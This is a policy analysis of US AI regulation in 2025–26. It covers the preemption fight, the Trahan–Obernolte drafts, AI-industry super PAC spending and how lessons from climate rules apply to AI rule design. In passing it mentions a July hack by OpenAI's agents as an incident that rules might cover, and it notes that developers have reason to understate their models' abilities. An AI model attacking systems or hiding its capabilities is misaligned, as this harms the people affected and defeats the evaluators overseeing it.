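Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the commerce committee, made the ban a condition of new broadband funding so that it would fit into a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, agreed with him on a five-year version and then changed her mind. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted with the majority once they knew they would lose.

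Senators voted on the ban separately, so they could reject it and still pass the president's tax cuts. The clean-energy amendment also had its own vote the same morning and failed, so the separate vote can't be the whole explanation. Republican governors and attorneys general probably made the difference. They had their own state laws and powers to protect, and nobody with similar standing in the party fought as hard for the clean-energy credits.

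Supporters of the ban then tried to add it to the annual defence bill. Trahan (2026) writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that when this failed, the White House turned to the Justice Department. Lori Trahan is a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts who has negotiated federal AI bills, so this is a participant's account.

The executive order Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some broadband money. But the task force has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with federal law or puts too heavy a burden on trade between states. The first argument is weak because Congress has passed hardly any law on AI safety. The second has been harder to win since 2023,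 when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

The order did not stop states from regulating frontier developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and Illinois began requiring audits in 2026. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced that law five months later, but its legislators were trying to change it well before Trump issued the order.

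### The bills that offered federal rules in return

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. It would have overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards.

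The draft copied much of what those three states require, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk, but its penalties were much tougher. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, while a developer that broke the federal rules for 90 days could have owed $90 million. A supporter of strict regulation could reasonably have accepted the override of state laws in exchange for these tougher penalties.

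Several safety groups rejected the bill anyway. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that states could not have responded to new dangers until the three years were up. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who wanted a compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation, and reports that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft.

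The Senate draft went further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. No state gives its officials this power over releases. The senators had not decided who would run the safety tests, and had published no text by mid-September.

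Preemption would compensate developers for accepting stricter duties by giving them a single set of rules to follow. The concessions they would make in return have grown quickly, from none in July 2025 to a possible federal veto over new models in September 2026.

### How a ceiling could become a floor

In the summer of 2026, Trahan and Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set safety and transparency requirements for developers. Trahan is now revising it to place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government order a developer to fix or pause a dangerous model. Developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents. That requirement could cover incidents like the July hack by OpenAI's agents, which SB 53 apparently did not cover.

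In June, Trahan backed federal AI rules that states could not exceed. She now calls the state laws a "blueprint" and counts stopping federal moratoriums among the achievements of people who care about AI safety. If the revised bill lets states add to its requirements, it will set a minimum standard instead of a limit.

If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and made that rule a ceiling, New York would have to give up its 72-hour deadline. A federal floor would let New York keep its deadline while the 15-day deadline applied everywhere else. With a floor, state laws would also still be in force if Congress later repealed its own.

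Developers get much less from a floor, because they would take on new federal duties and still have to follow every state law. Some might support a floor because they think the rules are needed or because it would bind their competitors, but companies that mainly object to conflicting state rules would have little reason to.

### What Democrats can do from January

Democrats will run the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. A ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them therefore has very little chance in the next two years, and its supporters can no longer count on adding it to a budget or defence bill. Democrats can also summon witnesses, and Greg Casar said before the election that they would call the heads of AI companies to Congress (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*).

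Passing a strict law is much harder, because Democrats would still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto. In September the heads of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). He has since brokered a voluntary safety accord with six companies, so he may be more flexible than that reply suggests.

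Democrats want binding duties and Trump wants to override state laws, so the obvious bargain is a strict federal law that bars states from going further. A Democratic Congress could still override state laws, but only in exchange for something substantial. If the two sides can't agree, the state laws stay in place. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible.

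### Two networks of donors

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the first large AI network, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and one national rulebook. Stan reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt a March 2026 White House plan to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams.

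Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Carson runs its Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs the Republican one. The network is tied to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, and that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. The restriction may have little effect, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other expenses and spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

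Published totals for the two networks differ widely. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). On the other side, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Citation Needed, where the researcher Molly White tracks what super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission, listed much smaller sums in July.

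| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What the network said it had raised | Over $140 million by April | Over $80 million by June |
| What its super PACs had reported raising by July | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| What its super PACs had spent by July | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |

The networks' own figures include nonprofits that do not report their income to the commission, and may include pledges that donors had not yet paid. Public First's super PACs seem to have spent more than they raised, probably because committees must report large election spending within a day or two but report donations much less often. Leading the Future gave its two party arms $10 million each in the spring, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so adding up the income of all three committees would count that $20 million twice.

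Later totals are higher partly because they cover more groups. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million spent on 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November. That includes spending by smaller groups such as the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, and the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group. About $50 million of that spending helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The total leaves out state races such as those in Texas, Illinois and California, where Meta set up its own committees to influence elections, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

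Spending is the best measure of how hard each side tried to influence voters. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October. The group finished the campaign with a little over $20 million unspent.

### Why Anthropic pays for the other side

Anthropic would have to obey the rules Public First wants. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups that oppose regulation. It described Public First Action as opposing federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards", a position that does not rule out preemption altogether. Amodei had also argued publicly against the ten-year ban in 2025.

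Critics suspect Anthropic wants policies that would help its business. White told the same station that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Laws that require what Anthropic already does would cost it little and could raise its rivals' costs. A reputation for safety may also attract customers and staff. But the revised FRONTIER Act could let the government pause Anthropic's models, and a long pause would cost the company far more than it has given to Public First Action. Anthropic may well believe in regulation and also expect to gain from some of it.

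People at OpenAI also disagree. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave money to the safety side. A spokesman for Ron Conway, another large donor to Leading the Future, said Conway regretted giving to it. Leading the Future reported no new donations from July to September. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

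### New York's 12th District

The most expensive contest for both networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million, about a third of its total spending as of July, against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's count. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which implies closer to $13 million in support. Bores lost, although his supporters outspent his opponents on either estimate.

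The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the group did not get a friendlier member of Congress. The primary was also a contest between local politicians with their own supporters, so the result is weak evidence of the advertising's effect.

Leading the Future may also have wanted to deter other state legislators from sponsoring AI bills. They now know that sponsoring one could bring $8 million of attacks in a later campaign. So far the threat does not seem to have worked very well. The governor of Illinois signed the first law requiring audits a month after Bores lost.

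### Win rates, safe seats and the national swing

A group can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed a win rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

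AI groups mostly avoided close races in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Of these races, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million of AI money for Graham the morning after the election, while Stan put the total at $4.8 million a day later. Late filings may explain the difference. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

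The table adds other contests from White's list in which AI groups spent at least $250,000.

| Race | Who spent the money | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
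| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Won |

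Six of the seven Republicans lost, including one whom Public First had supported. These losses fit a national swing to the Democrats better than a judgment by voters on either network. Trump had won South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024, so $4.8 million of advertising was unlikely to have decided a race that Republicans lost there. The swing also helped Public First, which had mostly supported Democrats.

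Few voters put AI first. Hashim and colleagues cite a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem. In the exit poll where 56 percent said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, the question named the subject, which makes people much more likely to mention it. Democratic campaigns still behaved as if the issue mattered. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in their advertising spending, ahead of crime.

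### Losing elections and winning amendments

The defeats show that AI money was not enough to prevent Republican losses in a bad year for the party. To learn whether the money won or lost any votes, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without it.

Donors may also be trying to influence likely winners. White thinks that money for safe candidates buys or rewards loyalty. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores, which could have supported 54 members of Congress at $150,000 each, a common payment among crypto groups. In the autumn the network spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsors a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. That makes little sense as a way to defeat regulation at the polls, but it might help the network be heard when Moran's colleagues negotiate the details.

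Companies can gain a great deal from changes to a bill's details. In 2025 they and their trade associations got the maximum fine in SB 53 reduced and its audits removed without defeating anyone in an election. The June draft would have overridden state laws on the "development" of AI. Adding the words "or deployment" would also have overridden Colorado's rules for employers and banks, and few voters would have noticed. Outsiders would struggle to trace such a change to a donor, because federal lobbying reports list the bills that companies lobby on but not the wording they ask for.

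A three-month launch delay could cost a company of Anthropic's size about 30 times the $28.4 million that Leading the Future had spent by mid-October. Donors could therefore find the spending worthwhile even if they lose most of the elections they try to influence.

Industry won its changes to SB 53 when few organised groups were watching. It is now less likely to get changes through Congress with so little scrutiny, because the safety side has its own money and staff. Carson's group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts against the preemption clause in the week that Trahan published her June draft.

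## What the cases share, and what that means for designing AI rules

Whoever writes a federal AI law in 2027 will influence both what it requires and how long it lasts. The table compares sixteen rules on climate, pollution and AI.

| Rule | Who bore the cost | Compensation | Profit from complying | Legal form | Party divide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price, 2012 | Large emitters and households | Free permits, tax cuts | For few firms | Statute | Sharp | Repealed after two years |
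| Canada's fuel charge, 2019 | Households and small firms | Rebates | Most households came out ahead | Statute, but cabinet could set the rate | Sharp | Cut to zero after six years |
| Canada's industrial carbon price, 2019 | Large emitters | Charge only above a standard | Yes, by selling credits | Federal and provincial law | Moderate | In force, but weaker |
| American clean-energy credits, 2022 | Taxpayers | None | Yes, for recipients | Budget statute | Sharp | Many ended or shortened after three years |
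| American sulphur dioxide cap, 1990 | Power companies and miners | Free allowances, little for miners | Yes, by selling allowances | Statute | Slight | Pollution fell and stayed down, market collapsed |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemical makers | Fund for poorer countries | Yes, by selling substitutes | Treaty | Slight | In force, and stricter |
| American HFC limits, 2020 | Chemical makers and equipment buyers | Free allowances | Yes, by selling substitutes | Statute and agency rules | Slight at first | Cap in force, equipment rule loosened |
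| Spain's coal closures, 2018 | Miners and their towns | Pensions, payouts, regional aid | No | Agreement and decree | Moderate | Mines closed |
| Germany's coal exit, 2020 | Coal companies, workers, regions | Over €40 billion | No | Statute | Main parties against the AfD | In force, faster in the west |
| EPA greenhouse-gas finding, 2009 | Carmakers and drivers | None | Yes, for makers of electric cars | Agency finding | Sharp | Repealed after sixteen years |
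| Biden's AI reporting duty, 2023 | Frontier developers | None | No | Executive order | Sharp | Revoked within fifteen months |
| Biden's chip export rule, 2025 | Chip and cloud firms | None | No | Agency rule | Moderate | Dropped before most duties began |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | Businesses that sell or use AI | None for most | No | Statute | Slight | Replaced before it began |
| EU duties on high-risk AI, 2024 | Businesses that sell or use AI | None | No | EU law | Slight | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
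| EU duties on general-purpose models, 2024 | AI developers | None | No | EU law | Slight | In force |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, 2025–26 | Large developers | None | No | Statutes | Slight | California's in force, others start in 2027 |

### Which features went with survival

Half of these rules are still in force or achieved their main aim. The others lost most of their effect or have yet to start.

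Six of the eight rules that lasted compensated people who bore the cost, compared with two of the eight that fell. The two that fell despite compensation were both carbon prices that households noticed. Spain and Germany could negotiate with miners' unions, but no organisation could accept a carbon rebate on behalf of every household. Unions also mattered after the oil shocks of the 1970s. In research that Campos and colleagues review, countries with proportional elections kept their high fuel taxes only where unions supported climate policy or stayed neutral.

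Regulated firms could make money by complying with four of the rules that lasted. Companies also made money from the clean-energy credits, but that did not save the credits, partly because Congress let companies with projects under way keep theirs. A firm has the most reason to defend a rule when repeal would end the income it gets from that rule.

All three measures that relied only on executive power fell, as did five of the other thirteen. The EU's duties on general-purpose models and the state laws on frontier developers have lasted so far without compensation, probably because they require little beyond what the largest developers were already doing.

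Some older rules also lasted because they led to changes that were expensive to undo. A closed mine may flood, and a factory that has switched coolants has new suppliers. An AI developer can disband a testing team in a week, so AI rules have less of this protection.

### Whether party control explains most reversals

A rule's design may matter much less to its survival than who wins the next election. All five rules that sharply divided the parties were reversed, and five of the eight reversals followed a change in the ruling party.

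The official US estimate of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide was $42 under Obama, $1 to $8 under Trump and $190 under Biden, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Costs Come First in a Reset Climate Agenda*. A rule that cuts emissions at $100 a ton would pass a cost-benefit test under Biden and fail under the other two, while one that costs 50 cents a ton would pass under all three. The paper argues that cheap climate policies are the most likely to last because they can appeal to both parties.

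But party control can't explain why one government keeps some rules and drops others. Carney abolished Canada's fuel charge and kept the industrial price. The Trump administration defended the cap on HFCs in the same month it loosened the limits on equipment. In Colorado, Democrats led the effort to replace a law Democrats had written. Party control seems to determine when many rules come under attack, while their costs and their defenders influence how much survives.

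These conclusions are tentative because the cases are few and well known for how they ended. Half of the rules in the table fell, but most climate policies survive. Choosing famous cases can also create a pattern where none exists. Suppose governments compensate the losers from half of 1,000 rules, and 10 percent of each half later fall. Compensation makes no difference in this example, but anyone who studied only four uncompensated rules that fell and four compensated rules that survived would conclude that it always works.

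Party control will matter again in January, when Democrats take over Congress. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) calls their plans a flood of AI legislation. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) says the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, which would leave it four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Needing Republican votes will make a law harder to pass but should also make it harder to repeal, because some Republicans will have voted for it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors of the June draft, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties".

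### Where AI differs from carbon

Coal mining was already shrinking when Spain and Germany set out to end it. But the number of people who earn money from AI is growing regardless of safety rules, so strict limits on development will face more opponents the longer governments wait. Disclosure rules are less vulnerable to this growing opposition.

AI chips lose most of their value within about five years, while a coal power station can run for forty, so limits on AI should be easier to sustain than limits on coal. Suppose one company owns $10 billion of new chips, another owns a new $10 billion power station, and both assets lose value evenly over those periods. If a government announces a ban three years ahead, the chips will be worth $4 billion when the ban starts and the power station $9.25 billion. Advance notice is therefore a cheap way to compensate chip owners. It helps developers less,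 because their value depends mostly on models they have not built yet.

Disagreement among the leading AI companies should also help rules last, because it gives AI rules richer defenders than climate rules had. Srivastav and Rafaty (2022), in *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism*, report that opponents of climate policy spent over $2 billion lobbying Congress from 2000 to 2016, roughly ten times what environmental groups and renewable-energy companies spent. By contrast, the super PACs of the two main AI networks had spent about as much as each other on elections by July 2026, though election spending is different from lobbying. AI rules could lose this financial support if Anthropic's new shareholders object to paying for the campaign.

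Rivalry with China mostly threatens limits on development, because opponents can say that a pause would let a military competitor catch up. The White House also cites foreign policy and national security in arguing that states should not regulate AI development, according to Biometric Update. But security fears can also produce sudden controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from public use. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes because Congress had given them nothing better.

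Stricter AI rules are popular, which helps them survive, though perhaps only slightly. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Concern about climate change was also widespread but did not make carbon taxes popular. Campos and colleagues cite a study in which 78 percent of Europeans accepted that people cause climate change, but only 33 percent supported taxes on fossil fuels. AI safety rules add no visible charge to household bills, so they may keep more of their support. However, Leicht points out in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that people who favour AI safety rules in polls rarely rank them among their priorities. Few of them may notice if a legislature weakens a rule.

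A serious AI incident could change opinion much faster than gradual warming has. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities, and Bullock describes a marked shift in the Trump administration's attitude over the next few months. Trahan said the announcement led her to support the June draft. An actual disaster would probably create more pressure for strict rules, but legislators acting in a panic might write bad ones that opponents would have good reason to repeal. Leicht adds that the first AI accident could be a catastrophe, with no smaller accident beforehand to serve as a warning.

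### Thresholds that spare small firms

Lawmakers can reduce the number of opponents by regulating only the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, does this by covering companies that invest heavily in AI research and development, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act's requirements also vary with a developer's size.

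The EU's data-protection law, in force since 2018, applies to businesses of almost every size. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study which found that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent and burdened smaller firms most.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too, since smaller models can also be dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a model trained on certain kinds of data could have dangerous abilities even if it scores poorly on general tests. It also cites the amount of initial training as an example of a threshold that went wrong.

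An agency could correct a bad threshold if the law allowed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom asked for advice after his veto, recommends thresholds that officials can easily update. A legislature could let the agency extend the law to more developers but keep the power to narrow it, so that a hostile administration couldn't exempt everyone. As computing gets cheaper, such a law might start to cover harmless firms, so the agency would also need to grant individual exemptions quickly and publish its reasons.

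### Tightening in stages

A law can start with duties that cost companies little and add harder ones later, as the Montreal Protocol did. This gives companies time to prepare, and those that prepare early will want their competitors to face the next stage on schedule. Illinois is taking a shorter version of this approach by not requiring audits until 2028.

But every new stage also gives opponents a date to campaign against. Canada's fuel charge rose each April, and businesses in the EU won a delay just before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. A fixed schedule may also be too slow to keep up with AI.

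Lawmakers could instead tie each stage to what AI can do. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its highest mark for adaptability to policies that include reviews triggered by specific technological advances. For example, a law might require stricter security once a developer's models can carry out AI research without human help. Developers would have a reason to understate their models' abilities, so outsiders would have to run the tests.

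### Auditors and insurers who earn from the rule

Compulsory audits would give auditors a reason to defend the law. Hickenlooper wants the next Senate leader to support outside evaluation. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the job, has a plan that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, has already praised the FRONTIER Act's audit provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

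Auditors would still be a small lobby. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, auditing firms would earn $50 million in total, enough for about 170 jobs at $300,000 each. German renewable energy, by comparison, supported hundreds of thousands of jobs.

Auditors may also be too friendly to the companies that hire them. Bullock expects the Illinois system to cause a race to the bottom, because developers will pay their auditors and can pick whoever gives them the least trouble. The June draft addressed this by having a federal agency license auditors, revoke the licences of bad ones and set rules on conflicts of interest. But Bullock notes that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to act on the auditor's findings.

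Insurers have more money at stake and could refuse to cover a developer that failed an audit. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that insurers, investment funds, cloud companies and customers make outside supervision a condition of doing business with a developer. Those contracts could outlast a change of government. But a developer can refuse to sign, and the largest can afford to go without insurance. The paper acknowledges these limits and treats contracts as a way to gain experience while legislators write a law, because lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

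### Legal protection for firms that comply

A safety law could give companies that follow it some protection from lawsuits, which they would lose if Congress repealed the law. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over mistakes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use their products, provided the developers publish certain technical details. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, offered a legal defence to developers that private safety bodies had certified.

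Nuclear power shows that such an arrangement can last. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear companies owe after an accident and requires them to carry insurance. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently extending it until 2065.

Victims could lose their right to full compensation, and developers would have less reason to be careful. Srivastav and Rafaty describe a similar dispute over a plan from the Climate Leadership Council, an American policy group. The plan would have taxed carbon and paid the money to the public, while protecting oil companies from lawsuits over their past emissions. Many environmental groups were outraged, but others thought the cuts in emissions were worth the concession.

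A narrower protection would answer part of the objection. Courts could presume that a developer took reasonable care if it passed its audits, but let an injured person prove otherwise. Van Hollen wants to make developers liable for the risks they create. A stricter liability law would make the protection more valuable to developers, so legislators could offer both together.

### Money for workers and the public

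A fund for office workers who lose their jobs to AI could be worthwhile, but it would not persuade builders to accept a limit on development.

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that the government might take about 3 percent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. Anthropic's recent revenue was $17 billion a quarter, so the company would contribute about $2 billion a year at that rate. If limits on data centres put about 89,000 builders out of work, paying each $150,000 would cost about $13 billion. The actual cost should be lower, because many would find other construction work.

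Workers may doubt that the money will arrive, so the law could give each of them a right to a payment, as Spain did.

Bernie Sanders's public wealth fund would create a much larger group of beneficiaries. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and in 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. An AI fund would need to be very large to create similar loyalty nationwide. A fund that held $250 billion in shares and paid out 4 percent a year would give each of about 260 million adults $38 a year. It would need $6.5 trillion to pay each of them $1,000.

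The dividend might also turn the public against limits on AI. Congress could weaken this incentive by paying the same dividend however AI shares performed, or by investing the fund across the whole economy. Either change would make the dividend less useful for sharing the gains from AI.

### A federal floor

With a federal floor, opponents have to win in Congress and in several states to remove every safety duty. A federal law could also do things that states can't easily do. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a very general safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents. The draft would also have established the federal AI centre in law and given it $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

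That footing matters because institutions are vulnerable too. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that governments should have concentrated on building AI safety institutes, which provoked less opposition than binding rules. The American institute has since lost most of its influence without any large campaign against it.

The main obstacle is that many developers and Republican leaders want federal law to override state laws. Bullock suggests overriding only the state duties that a federal law directly replaces, and expects most safety groups to support or at least tolerate this. The law could also end the override automatically if Congress later weakened the federal duties. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower than the June draft's, but Carson's group still objects to it in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

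States have a practical reason to keep their laws while this argument continues. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

### Review dates and the case for easy revision

A lasting rule can do harm if it doesn't change with the technology. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws aimed at a particular technology tend to lock in early designs and protect large companies from competition. Dickinson would rely mainly on older laws against fraud and negligence, which courts can adapt to new products. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that older laws can be used against frontier developers. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, which could be too late for the catastrophic risks that frontier laws cover.

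Changeable rules also discourage investment. American regulators can cut the returns they allow power companies after the companies have invested. Campos and colleagues cite a study estimating that the companies would eventually own 59 percent more capital if regulators could make a binding promise not to do this. Doubt about whether safety rules will last could likewise discourage AI companies from building testing teams.

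A regular review lets legislators correct a law without repealing it. An expiry date is much riskier, because the law ends if Congress does nothing. For example, if supporters have an 80 percent chance of passing a renewal bill every three years, the law has about a 41 percent chance of surviving four such votes. If the law instead stays in force unless opponents repeal it, and they have a 10 percent chance of doing so in each three-year period, it has about a 66 percent chance of lasting the same twelve years.

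Governments can also use reviews to weaken a law. Campos and colleagues describe a study of climate laws in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand, which found that flexible provisions made the laws easier to update but also gave governments room to retreat. One safeguard is an independent body that publishes its advice, so that a government that rejects the advice has to do so openly. Britain created one under its Climate Change Act of 2008. All the main parties supported the act, but in 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal it.

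US Senator Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee on AI, which could review the rules regularly. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the Senate should do its work on AI in public, because much of it happened behind closed doors in 2023. Public reviews would also make it harder for companies to weaken a rule through technical changes that nobody else notices.
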